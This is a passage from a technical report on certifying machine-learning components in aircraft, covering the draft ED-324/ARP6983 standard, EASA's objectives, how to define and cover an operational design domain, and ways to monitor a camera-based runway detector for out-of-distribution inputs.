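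The other is AIR6987/ER-027, a 25-page taxonomy published on 12 December 2024. It classifies AI techniques, particularly those of supervised learning. According to its entry, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations. The developer of the runway finder can use its vocabulary, but it contains no requirements to comply with.

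### What the existing standards lacked

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, summarises the statement of concerns. The committee was concerned about the loss of traceability from requirements to code and about gaps in the training data. Such gaps can lead to unintended behaviour that the usual reviews and tests are poor at finding and that designers may struggle to explain.

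Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, testers measure test coverage, for example. This is how much of the code their tests have exercised, and any unexercised code needs an explanation. In a neural network, every neuron is active to some degree on every input, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. One photograph of a runway on a clear day would exercise the whole runway finder without providing any evidence of how it performs in snow.

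The committee was also concerned about integrating learned components, which engineers describe with probabilities, into conventional deterministic systems. Engineers have to account for the resulting uncertainty wherever the two interact, and Bezzecchi and colleagues include operational monitoring and the logging of behaviour among the affected areas. The committee therefore seems to have recognised monitoring as a gap by 2021, but this is not evidence of what the draft standard does about it.

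### The machine learning constituent

The draft's central concept is the machine learning constituent, the counterpart of EASA's AI/ML constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines it as a bounded set of one or more learned models and the data processing "required for their execution". Engineers treat this set as a single entity for assurance purposes, and it may consist of hardware, software or both.

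Constituents fall into two categories. A category 1 constituent contains whole items. In the runway finder, it could contain two software items, the network and the code that crops the image. A category 2 constituent is part of an item. For example, a single software item might contain the network, its image processing and unrelated display code, and the constituent would be only the network and its image processing.

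EASA defines a constituent as a collection of items that together support one function, which fits category 1 more naturally. In category 2, the constituent's boundary splits an item. Engineers assign assurance levels to items, so the display code, though outside the constituent, would probably have to share the level of the program that contains the network.

The published definition also leaves unclear whether the domain monitor is part of the constituent, though the full draft may resolve this. The network can run without a monitor, so one written in ordinary code is arguably not "required for" its execution and would be outside the constituent. A learned monitor would be a model, so it would have to belong to either the network's constituent or its own. EASA, by contrast, lists ODD monitoring among the requirements for the constituent in DA-02. An applicant who uses both documents may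 have to define the constituent's boundary separately for each, or explain to the assessor why one boundary satisfies both.

### The development process

Aviation engineers traditionally draw their development process as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. The draft standard uses a W made of two connected Vs, one for creating the learned model and one for putting it into the aircraft's software and hardware.

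Engineers start at system level with a functional hazard assessment, which identifies how the function could fail and how serious each failure would be. The assessment determines the assurance level, and the draft cannot be used if that level is too high. The engineers then write requirements for the constituent and lay out its logical architecture. For the runway finder, the monitoring requirements that EASA wants under DA-02 seem to belong in this step.

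The next steps are collecting and preparing the data, dividing it into training, validation and test sets, and building and training the model. During this work, engineers also validate that the requirements and architecture are correct and complete, and verify that the data, the processing and the trained model meet those requirements. Leaving snow conditions out of the requirements is a validation problem, because the model could still meet every requirement listed.

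The second V connects to the existing standards for software (DO-178C) and hardware (DO-254), which stay as they are. Before this step, the applicant has to ensure that the model will keep its performance on the real equipment. Suppose engineers trained the runway finder on a workstation with 32-bit numbers and converted it to 8-bit numbers to suit a small processor in the aircraft. Tests of the software item alone can show that it multiplies correctly, but according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers can judge whether the implemented model is faithful to the trained one only after integrating it into the wider system or software. A monitor that reads the network's internal values would need the same check, since the conversion could shift those values relative to the monitor's alarm threshold.

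The committee's objectives vary with the safety effect of the function, so a DAL D constituent should need less evidence than a DAL C one. In the slides, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, possibly with reports on known problems. This suits a frozen model, but its qualification doesn't change with operating conditions, so the runway finder is still qualified on the snowy morning.

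### Scope and assurance levels

The first issue of the standard covers supervised learning in which training ends before the model enters service. It applies to airborne and ground equipment and to crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The highest permitted assurance level is DAL C for airborne items and either AL 3 or SWAL 2 for ground systems, depending on which of two ground standards the developer uses. Level 1 is the strictest on both ground scales.

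The committee presents this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. It also reflects the lack of consensus so far on guidance for levels A and B, which Bezzecchi and colleagues report.

EASA's Issue 02 sets the same limit for aircraft but a stricter one for ground systems, where EASA would initially refuse constituents that contain any item at AL 1, 2 or 3, or at SWAL 1 or 2.

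| Scale | Highest level in the draft standard | Highest level EASA would initially accept under Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|
| DAL (airborne) | C | C |
| AL (ground) | 3 | 4 |
| SWAL (ground) | 2 | 3 |

The difference does not affect the runway finder, which is airborne. It would affect a camera in a control tower that warns controllers about vehicles on the runway, if the safety assessment put it at AL 3. The camera's developer could follow the standard in full and still have a product that EASA would not initially accept. EASA intends to revisit its limits as experience grows, so the two documents may converge.

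The draft's first issue also leaves out unsupervised learning, for which EASA has a first set of objectives. EASA's Issue 02 covers human factors, but the committee has put human factors and information security outside the draft's first issue and assigned them to separate subgroups. This is a significant omission for a domain monitor. The draft may help an applicant develop software that detects snow, but the applicant will need another source for how the warning should appear to the pilot and what the pilot can reasonably do with it at 300 feet.

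### What members have said about the ODD and monitoring

The committee has said little in public about the ODD, and the text of its August 2025 slides mentions neither the ODD nor monitoring. The most relevant statement in that text is that the standard takes a systematic approach to limiting development errors and unintended behaviour at system level.

Individual committee members have said a little more in EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025), a series of video interviews. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, one of the three authors above, appears in one episode as a committee member. The next episode, released in April 2025, features Serres, Françoise Triboulet of EASA and Ganesh Pai of KBR. Its topics include the traceability between the draft and EASA's concept paper, and the definition of the operating environment. These topics suggest that the draft has system-level material on operating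 conditions, perhaps similar to EASA's OD, and that someone has mapped the draft to EASA's objectives.

Cofer et al. also report that the FAA classes a model's output as intended behaviour if the input is inside the ODD and unintended behaviour otherwise, whether or not the output is correct. If the runway finder placed its corners perfectly on a snow-covered runway, the output would still count as unintended. The FAA wants modelling data to cover the whole domain of valid inputs, since this data defines the intended behaviour. These definitions make the ODD's boundary important, but they do not require the system to detect when an input falls outside it. They are the FAA's definitions and may not match the draft's.

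Kaakai and other researchers have proposed a way to define the ODD through the data itself. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) contrast this with work that monitors the ODD through system variables, and they consider the concept of an ODD not well defined. A research proposal by one member is weak evidence of what a large committee has agreed, although it would be natural for the co-chair's ideas to influence the draft.

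The draft itself would settle most of this, but access to it is restricted. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025 and directed reviewers to EUROCAE's online workspace, where non-members had to register. The public material therefore cannot confirm whether the draft contains any objective on monitoring inputs or, if it does, whether that objective distinguishes the OD from the ODD, covers OoD inputs inside the declared limits, or sets any expectation for detection rate, delay or independence. It is also unclear how much of Draft 7 remains after the comments.

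### Status in December 2026

The target date for the process document has slipped several times. When the two bodies announced the taxonomy in December 2024, David Alexander of SAE expected the committee to finish the process document in 2025 (EUROCAE, 2024). The first SAE ballot, a formal vote on the draft, ended on 7 April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. That August the committee was still working through them. It planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026.

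In its annual report, EUROCAE gave the third quarter of 2026 as the new target for ED-324. It also reported that the open consultation drew extensive comments and that there had since been strong agreement on the technical content. EUROCAE's web page for the group, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

That last date is probably approximate, since EUROCAE seems to use the end of a period to mean "around then". The same page gives 31 December 2024 for the taxonomy, which came out on 12 December, and 31 December 2020 for the statement of concerns, which SAE issued four months after that date. The page is undated, so EUROCAE may not have set the date in response to the missed third-quarter target. Still, the end of 2026 is the only one of these targets that has not passed.

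As of 5 December 2026, there is no public sign that SAE or EUROCAE has published ED-324/ARP6983, or that SAE has held the second ballot. An applicant should treat the standard as an unfinished draft and would be unwise to plan a certification schedule that relies on its publication by the end of the month.

### What an applicant lacks in the meantime

After ED-324 is published, authorities will still have to recognise it before it becomes a means of compliance. The FAA recognises DO-178C through an advisory circular, and EASA does so through its acceptable means of compliance. Recognition can be fairly quick. EASA acknowledged ED-321, on the endurance of hybrid-electric engines, as a proposed means of compliance about ten months after EUROCAE published it in early 2024. If ED-324 came out at the end of 2026 and took as long, it would reach the same stage in about October 2027.

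According to EUROCAE, EASA has already referred to the draft in NPA 2025-07, which suggests that it intends to use the finished standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report EASA's conditions, which are that the standard should still cover both aircraft and air traffic systems, keep its end-to-end scope, and reflect a wide range of industry practice from several use cases. EASA's main concern is whether the standard will be ready in time for the rulemaking.

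More basically, the FAA thinks the draft emphasises the development process too much and the evaluation of the finished model too little. An applicant could carefully write, trace, review and test a monitor's requirements and still have a monitor that misses half of the snow-covered runways. A process standard can reveal such a weakness, but someone still has to decide whether that miss rate is acceptable.

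The committee describes the draft as focused on learning assurance, which is another reason not to expect too much on monitoring. EASA treats learning assurance as one part of AI assurance and places EXP-05 in a different part, on development and post-operations explainability. The finished standard could therefore provide means of compliance for most of EASA's objectives on data and training but none for EXP-05. The mapping that EUROCAE's interviewees discussed would show whether this is so.

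Until EASA recognises a standard, the developer of the runway finder has no agreed method to cite and must propose one for its project. This is feasible, since EASA has already used Certification Review Items and special conditions, based on the concept papers, for the first AI applications. In the United States, Collins Aerospace agreed a method with the FAA for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The company submitted a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. But that function was rated DAL D and only advised the pilot, so it is a limited precedent for a camera function used close to the ground.

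The drawback is that the applicant must negotiate details a standard might have settled, perhaps twice if it wants approval in both Europe and the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend building learned components modularly so that they can satisfy the stricter authority on each point. For the runway finder, this could mean keeping the monitor separate from the network, with its own requirements and test records, so that a later change in the standard's boundaries would not force a redesign. The applicant will also lack worked examples for some time. The committee is preparing a report on use cases showing how to apply the standard, but EUROCAE's page now gives a target date of 30 June 2027.

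## Defining a domain that a monitor can check

The applicant has to write down the boundaries a monitor will check before anyone can build it. EASA divides this work among three objectives in Issue 02. The applicant defines the OD under CO-04 and derives the parameters of the ODD under DA-03, and experts review the result under DA-07. For the runway finder, the hard part is finding parameters that describe what affects the network and that the aircraft can measure in flight.

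### From operating conditions to ODD parameters

The work under CO-04 starts with operational scenarios, which describe how a pilot will use the function. EASA wants these to include degraded modes as well as normal approaches, so in one scenario the guidance might disappear at 300 feet. The OD specifies the conditions under which the scenarios take place. In EASA's landing use case, the OD's main parameters are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather.

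Under DA-03, the applicant defines the ODD's parameters and traces each one to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one. Some have none because they come from the sensor. EASA mentions the brightness and contrast of a camera's images, and blur from vibration. Blur can smear the runway's edges across several pixels. Suppose tests show that the network's error in locating the runway's corners doubles once blur exceeds three pixels, and the applicant sets the limit there. This limit is a derived requirement, meaning that it does not come from a higher-level requirement, so under DA-08 the applicant has to pass it on to the engineers responsible for the whole system and its safety assessment. They might find that engine vibration at approach power causes more than three pixels of blur.

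A parameter that appears in both domains can have a different range in each. EASA allows a narrower range in the ODD for conditions in which the network does not perform well enough. If the OD includes heavy rain and the ODD only light rain, the system should still work as intended in heavy rain, but without relying on the network. It might withdraw the guidance, for example, but it can do so only if something detects the heavy rain.

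In exceptional cases, the ODD's range can be wider than the OD's to improve the model's performance. For example, if the OD allows approaches up to 5 degrees either side of the runway's centreline, the engineers might train the network on images up to 8 degrees off, so that 5 degrees is well within the training range. An aeroplane 6 degrees off is then outside the OD but inside the ODD, so a monitor that checks only the ODD will not flag it.

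Other parameters have no natural unit. An image in EASA's landing use case has 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers. Each number has a range, but these ranges don't exclude any picture the camera can take. EASA notes that some parameters, especially in computer vision, need a semantic definition, which is based on what the picture shows. The applicant could define a runway as snow-free if two people who label the image judge that snow covers less than 10% of the surface. This gives the people who prepare the training data a rule, but the aircraft still has no way to apply it.

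### Ranges that depend on one another

EASA also expects the applicant to consider dependencies, where the permitted range of one parameter varies with the value of another. Suppose the ODD covers distances of 0.5 to 3 nautical miles from the runway threshold and approach angles of 2 to 4 degrees. These determine the permitted height above the threshold:

height = distance × tan(angle)

The permitted height is about 32 to 65 metres at half a nautical mile (926 metres) and about 194 to 389 metres at 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres).

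If the engineers record the domain as two separate ranges, 0.5 to 3 miles for distance and 32 to 389 metres for height, an aeroplane at 350 metres and half a mile out passes both checks. But its approach angle is about 21 degrees, and from there the runway has a shape that was not in the network's training data. An aeroplane at 35 metres and 3 miles out also passes, which is more dangerous because its angle is only about 0.4 degrees and it may be close to hitting something. A joint check, which calculates the angle from the height and distance, rejects both positions. About two thirds of the combinations that the separate checks accept are outside the intended domain.

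The applicant can avoid this problem by declaring distance and angle instead of distance and height, because the ranges for distance and angle are independent. Other dependencies are easier to miss. If the minimum visibility is 5,000 metres, the camera may not see the runway from 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres) away. The applicant could set the minimum to 5,000 metres or 1.5 times the distance, whichever is greater, which gives about 8,300 metres at 3 nautical miles.

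A joint check also depends on accurate measurements. A height error of 10 metres changes the calculated angle by about 0.1 degrees at 3 miles but by 0.6 degrees at half a mile. An aeroplane on a permitted 3.5-degree approach could therefore appear to be above 4 degrees shortly before landing. The distance should come from a source other than the network's corner positions, because if the network has placed the runway corners on a road, a distance calculated from them will be the distance to the road.

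Even a perfect joint check covers only the declared parameters. An image with the new greenhouses beside the threshold would still pass if, for example, the aeroplane were 1 mile out at 97 metres, on a 3-degree approach in good visibility, with the sun, brightness, contrast and blur all in range.

### Categories of data

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, sort the data that a learned function may receive into categories that distinguish such cases. Kaakai co-chairs the EUROCAE group, and the ideas developed in discussions with the joint committee's ODD working group. The paper presents its categories as reference terms for the future industry standard. EASA lists nearly the same categories in its anticipated MOC for DA-03, so an applicant will probably need them under both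 documents.

| Category | Meaning | Runway example | Implication for a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | 1 mile, 3 degrees | Accept |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at a permitted extreme | 1 mile, 4 degrees | Accept, but a small measurement error can cause an alarm |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at permitted extremes, in a combination the function should handle | 0.5 miles, 4 degrees | Accept, with the same risk of false alarms |
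| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at extremes, in a combination outside the intended function | 0.5 miles, 389 metres high | Reject, which takes a joint check |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD; includes infeasible corner cases | 5 miles, 3 degrees | Reject, and keep the input from the network |
| Inlier | Appears to be inside the ODD because of a data error | 1 mile, with 100 feet recorded as 100 metres | Compare with a different source |
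| Novelty | Inside the declared limits, but a missing parameter would have excluded it | The greenhouses | Possibly undetectable |

The paper's definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" parameter at its extreme, which would include every edge case. The paper's examples, and its statement that the categories do not overlap, suggest that the definition was meant to require two or more.

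Edge cases and feasible corner cases are inside the ODD, so the network has to handle them correctly. If an aeroplane flies at exactly 4 degrees and measurement errors are equally likely in either direction, a monitor with its limit at 4 degrees will raise an alarm about half the time. The applicant could set the alarm limit slightly higher if it has shown that the network also works up to that limit.

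An inlier is dangerous because it is a wrong value that falls within the permitted range. An aeroplane 1 mile out at 100 feet (30 metres) is on an angle of less than 1 degree. If the software reads the 100 as metres, it calculates an angle of 3.1 degrees, near the middle of the permitted range. A monitor that uses the same figure will repeat the error. Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking with a dissimilar input. For the runway finder, this could be a radio altimeter, which measures height with radio waves.

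Novelties result from an incomplete description of the domain. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off function whose ODD has only two parameters, altitude and airspeed as a Mach number. If the engineers left out air temperature, a warm day can produce an input that is within both ranges but wrong for the circumstances. The same image of snow on the runway, with the same danger, is an outlier if the ODD excludes snow and a novelty if nobody thought of it.

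Kaakai and colleagues argue that monitoring may not detect novelties, because if the system could detect the relevant feature, engineers would have made it a parameter. This is convincing for monitors that check named parameters, but less so for OoD detectors, which do not rely on a list of parameters and might react to the greenhouses. Kaakai and colleagues also accept that a system may sometimes catch the effects of a novelty, when the output leaves its permitted range.

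The category also depends on whether the applicant is considering the constituent's domain or the model's, since Kaakai and colleagues give the model its own ODD inside the constituent's. In the take-off example, the constituent covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, but the model's domain starts at sea level because there was too little data from below it. Take-off data from an airport at −500 feet is therefore an outlier for the model but can be nominal for the constituent, which has to accept the data, keep it from the model and use another function. This requires a check between the constituent's input and the model, in addition to any check at the constituent's outer boundary.

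### The expert review

If a monitor may miss novelties, the review under DA-07 is the best opportunity to prevent them. In the anticipated MOC, EASA wants experts in system integration and constituent development to review the parameters, ranges and interdependencies for correctness and completeness. They should also review parameters defined by meaning, such as weather or time of year, and check that the ODD is consistent with the OD and the functional requirements.

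EASA's landing use case has eight named parameters, the six from the OD plus brightness and contrast. None of them describes the runway surface unless "weather" includes it, and the sky may be clear when there is snow on the ground. A pilot who flies in winter would probably notice this gap at once. A machine-learning engineer might instead ask whether the camera's automatic exposure darkens a runway surrounded by snow, but neither is as likely to think of greenhouses.

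EASA does not specify how many experts are enough or how they can tell that the list is complete. It suggests that the applicant could stop refining the ODD once the model or constituent meets certain performance requirements. This rule is practical, but it would not reveal a forgotten condition such as snow, because the test images would probably lack it too.

### Writing the domain as a table

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues at DLR propose a format for the domain that both people and software can read. They adapt a table from ISO 34503, a standard for automated road vehicles. Each row lists a condition with its value and unit, and marks the condition as included or excluded. The rows cover scenery, the environment, and dynamic elements such as other aircraft. For the ODD, they add rows for the influence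 of other system components, plus two columns. One column gives the expected distribution of each parameter, which a monitor needs for the "distribution" part of EXP-05, and the other gives the sensor that supplies the data.

This format permits every combination of included values. A table with rows for distance and height would therefore permit a height of 350 metres at a distance of half a mile, and the applicant would have to add a row for the angle to rule this out. Any condition missing from the table, such as snow, is treated as having no effect on the system, an assumption that the applicant has to validate.

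Werner and colleagues tested the framework on PyCASX, an experimental collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of advisories. Its OD includes altitudes of 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots and vertical rates up to 5,000 feet a minute. For the network that gives vertical advisories, they replaced absolute altitude with the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, since only the difference matters to that network.

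They call this step projection, and the runway finder needs it too. The OD might give the runway's width as 30 metres, but the network's input is in pixels. In a 512-pixel image with a 60-degree field of view, that runway is about 14 pixels wide at half a mile and just over 2 at 3 miles. The applicant might then have to reduce the maximum distance for narrow runways.

Werner and colleagues report that their ODD is more detailed than earlier ones for the same application. Detail makes omissions less likely, but the choice of attributes still depends partly on what they call the developers' subjective judgement. For example, one row of the PyCASX OD excludes adverse weather of any kind, which no monitor could check until someone defined "adverse".

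### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) derive the domain from recorded data in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They argue that experts can often state the range of a single parameter, but the relations between parameters can be almost impossible to define in advance.

In their method, each recorded combination of parameter values becomes an anchor point. Around each anchor i, a function α_i(x) measures how close a new combination x is, with a value of 1 at the anchor that falls towards 0 further away. The overall affinity of x to the domain is

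α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) × (1 − α_2(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two nearby anchors give values of 0.6 and 0.5 and all the others give almost zero, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The combination belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold with held-out recorded data, so that it should wrongly exclude at most a chosen share of similar new data. Engineers can also supply examples from outside the domain, and the algorithm then shrinks the functions around nearby anchors until those examples have a low affinity.

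The method was tested on two collision avoidance networks, a vertical one with 622,110 anchor points and a horizontal one with 385,925. The derived domains were compared with the known ODDs at a million test points for each network. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. However, with the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of similar data, the method accepted only 59% of the points inside the known vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The recorded encounters did not cover large parts of either ODD.

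In another test, they removed a region from the vertical data to see whether the method would leave it out of the domain. The method wrongly accepted 4.2% of points in that region, and 0.55% after they gave it examples from the region labeled as outside the domain. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data, wrongly accepted 55%.

For the runway finder, this method would reject 350 metres at half a mile without anyone having to think of the angle, because nobody flies there. It might also reject 4-degree approaches, which are permitted but rare. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit: the derived domain reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If the recordings include many dangerous approaches, the domain will include them. The method also cannot use a parameter that nobody recorded, so it still needs the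 experts' review. Christensen and colleagues present the method as a support for expert knowledge.

### Showing that the data cover the domain

Once the boundaries are defined, the applicant has to show that its data cover the space inside them. In the anticipated MOC for objective DM-08, EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness. Coverage matters because the monitor will accept any input inside the ODD, including one from a region where nobody has tested the network.

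The number of combinations grows quickly with each parameter. Suppose the applicant divides distance into 10 intervals, approach angle into 8, lateral offset into 10, the sun's height into 11, its direction into 12 and visibility into 5. That makes 528,000 combinations. A single approach passes through all 10 distance intervals, but the other values hardly change, so it would take at least 52,800 approaches to cover every combination once.

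Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to reduce the number. The engineers first merge related parameters where this hides no safety-relevant difference. They then analyse how the remaining parameters depend on one another, and remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. Next they divide each parameter into intervals, or bins, and count the combinations of bins that contain at least one data point:

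coverage = covered combinations / required combinations

The result has to be 1. Otherwise, the method lists the missing combinations, and the engineers create new test scenarios from them.

The test case was VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system with five input variables, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues cut this to 192,000 by using one bin each for the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical rate. They then removed combinations in which the two aircraft could not come within 100 feet vertically in the time left. For example, with 10 seconds left and a maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet a minute, an altitude difference of more than about 630 feet is safe. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations. Their 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work covered 2,001 of these, or 2.62%.

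The low figure shows that a large data set can leave most of a domain untested, but it doesn't count against the method, since nobody had designed those scenarios for coverage. The reductions are more open to question. Stefani and colleagues emphasise the last step, which removed 60% of the remaining combinations, but the earlier step had already removed 99.7%. Because the previous advisory has only one bin, a combination counts as covered after a test with any one of the nine possible values. Aircraft that are moving apart can also turn back towards each other, so calling all such encounters non-critical seems generous.

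Stefani and colleagues state that a covered combination has only been exercised, and that the network may still be wrong there. Their method also does not yet handle categories without a natural order, so for the runway finder it can easily include sun height but not a category such as "greenhouses beside the runway".

A data set with one image per combination of conditions would be complete but not representative, because rare conditions would count as much as common ones. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the literature still lacks a comprehensive process that satisfies EASA's requirements for both completeness and representativeness.

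### What the aircraft can measure in flight

A well-defined parameter is useful to a monitor only if the aircraft can determine its value during the approach. Werner and colleagues point out that some parameters have no sensor of their own, such as the weather in an image, but still belong in the ODD because the training data must include them. Their sensor column makes these cases easy to find. For the runway finder, it might look like this:

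| Parameter | Source in flight | Quality of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, approach angle, lateral offset | Satellite position and a runway database | Direct, apart from measurement error |
| Height and direction of the sun | Time, position and heading | Direct |
| Brightness, contrast, blur | The image | Direct, but without identifying the cause |
| Visibility | Airport weather report | Possibly out of date, or no report at all |
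| Snow on the runway, visible markings | The image or a report from the ground | Indirect |
| Unfamiliar objects | The image | No declared limit to compare with |

EASA's landing use case has the same gap. The system receives satellite position and terrain data, monitors its sensors and image characteristics, and determines whether to enable its output. Weather is one of the use case's OD parameters, but the listed interfaces include no source of weather data.

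If the aircraft cannot measure a condition, the applicant could make the limit an instruction to the pilot, since CO-04 also covers operational limitations. The flight manual could prohibit using the runway finder when there is snow on the runway. This is easy to implement, and reasonable for a display that only supplements the view from the window, but it fails if the pilot learns about the snow too late.

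The applicant could also check something measurable that usually accompanies the condition. For example, a system that switched itself off below 5 °C would need only a thermometer to avoid most snow. However, it would be unavailable for much of the Finnish winter, even when the runway is clear, and it could still encounter old snow on a mild afternoon. If neither solution is acceptable, the monitor must rely on the image alone.

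## Choosing a way to detect inputs outside the domain

For conditions that a monitor has to infer from the camera image, such as snow on the runway, EASA suggests an out-of-distribution (OoD) discriminator in MOC-SA-01-3 but does not explain how it should work.

The developer can check the readings of other sensors, general properties of the image, values inside the network, or the network's output. The choice is difficult because a method that detects one problem well may detect others poorly. The aircraft can leave the ODD, the camera can produce an image unlike the training data, and the network can put the corners in the wrong place, and any of these can happen without the others.

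### The discriminator in EASA's work with Daedalean

EASA's suggestion goes back to a project with Daedalean that ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used landing guidance as its example. EASA described the resulting report as a first major step in defining learning assurance. The report describes two ways to check that images come from the intended operating conditions. Engineers can list operating parameters, such as altitude and time of day, and compare their values with the expected distributions. They can also build a "distribution discriminator", a detector that must meet requirements they set in advance. A discriminator is harder to interpret than a list, but it can be more powerful and depends less on which parameters the engineers thought to list.

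A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, examined the subject in more detail, this time for a camera system that detects other aircraft. Its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, is dated 2024 only because EASA and Daedalean later added an appendix on graphics processors.

Many statistical tests for comparing distributions work poorly on images, which have hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Cima and colleagues therefore propose reducing each image to a few numbers and testing those. If the numbers do not fit their expected distribution, the images cannot fit theirs either. But images that pass the test may still be unusual in some way that the reduction removed. For example, a test of average brightness may not distinguish a snow-covered runway on a dull day from a dry one in sunshine.

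Engineers can choose the numbers themselves or have a neural network learn them. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. During training, the learning algorithm minimises the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. Suppose the average difference per pixel is below 0.02 for 99% of ordinary runway images, and the applicant sets the alarm threshold at 0.02. An image with the new greenhouses might have a difference of 0.05 and trigger the alarm. However, the autoencoder might rebuild long white roofs well despite never having processed one, because they are simple shapes.

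In their sections on OoD detection, Cima and colleagues describe methods but report no tests of a detector. They illustrate dimensionality reduction with small images of handwritten digits. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a project with the FAA in which Daedalean evaluated a detector. The team flew its landing system on eighteen approaches in Florida in March 2021. Its safety assessment includes the OoD detector's precision and recall, and examples of images the detector missed.

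Experts disagree about how much a system may rely on such a detector. Cima and colleagues cite an experimental taxiing system in which an autoencoder checks the camera images. Its developers did not use the autoencoder to enforce safety because they did not consider it a trusted component. Cima and colleagues want the detector to be an essential part of the safety argument, with the same kind of statistical analysis as the main function. They also want a careful estimate of the probability that an OoD input gets past it. An applicant that adopts EASA's suggestion therefore has to produce this evidence for its own detector and cannot take it from the reports.

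### Checks on measured parameters

Instead of using the image, the simplest monitor takes values such as position, height and time from other sensors, converts them into the units of the ODD and compares them with the declared limits, separately or jointly. The conversion needs some care. Torens, Jünger and colleagues used a satellite receiver that gave altitude relative to a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, so their software had to subtract the terrain height, taken from a map, to get the height above ground (*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, 2025).

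The threshold is the declared limit, with an allowance for measurement error. The whole check can be ordinary code that a reviewer can trace to requirements. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify such rule-based monitors.

This check detects any departure from the measured limits, even when the image looks normal. It misses the snow, the greenhouses and a smear on the lens, because none of them changes the sensor readings. It also does not measure how well the network is performing, so an aeroplane on a 4.1-degree approach triggers the alarm when the limit is 4 degrees, even if the network works perfectly there.

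### Checks on image properties

A monitor can also calculate a few general properties of each image before the network processes it. Torens and colleagues chose four after interviewing experts on environment perception. They scale each property to between 0 and 1.

| Property | Calculation | What an unusual value may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Average grey value of all pixels, divided by 255 | Under- or overexposure |
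| Saturation | Average strength of colour, divided by 255 | Haze |
| Entropy | −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by 8, where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i | Low contrast |
| Edges | Share of pixels with a value of at least 25 after a filter that highlights sharp changes | Blur, if the share is low |

The applicant can set fixed limits, perhaps as part of the ODD, or derive them from the training images. To derive them, Torens and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to each image property and cut off the extremes. If the cut-off removes 1% at each end, about 2% of ordinary images will fall outside the limits for any given property. With four independent properties and an alarm when any one is out of range, the monitor will flag nearly 8% of ordinary images. Adding properties makes the monitor more sensitive but increases false alarms.

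These checks are suited to faults that affect the whole image, such as a blurred lens or a camera blinded by the sun, but are poor at detecting small changes. From half a mile away on a 3-degree approach, a runway 30 metres wide and 1,000 metres long covers only about 130 of the 262,144 pixels in a 512-by-512 image. If snow raises the brightness of those pixels from 0.3 to 0.9, the average for the whole image rises by only 0.0003. Snow on the surrounding fields would have a much larger effect, but the monitor would react to it even if the runway was clear.

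Cima and colleagues suggest calculating the properties for parts of the image as well as the whole. For the runway finder, the monitor needs a way to select which part to examine. If it uses the network's corners on the snowy morning, it will examine the road. Calculating the runway's expected position from satellite data would be better.

When the monitor checks the image also matters. Many systems adjust a dark image to a standard brightness before passing it to the network. A brightness check after this step will always measure the standard value, even though the dark parts of the image may have lost detail. Camera settings also affect the result. Balduzzi and colleagues used a camera with a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, and in poor light its images were darker than the scene looked to human eyes. A monitor could therefore reject an image as too dark while the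 pilot can see the runway clearly.

### Distance in the network's internal features

A neural network processes an image in layers, each computing new numbers from those in the previous layer. The numbers in a late layer, called features, summarise the aspects of the image that the network uses for its output. Engineers can record the features of the training images and then measure how far a new image's features are from them.

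One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the list of features for the new image, μ is the average feature list over the training images, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The distance is large when a feature is extreme or when a combination of features is unusual.

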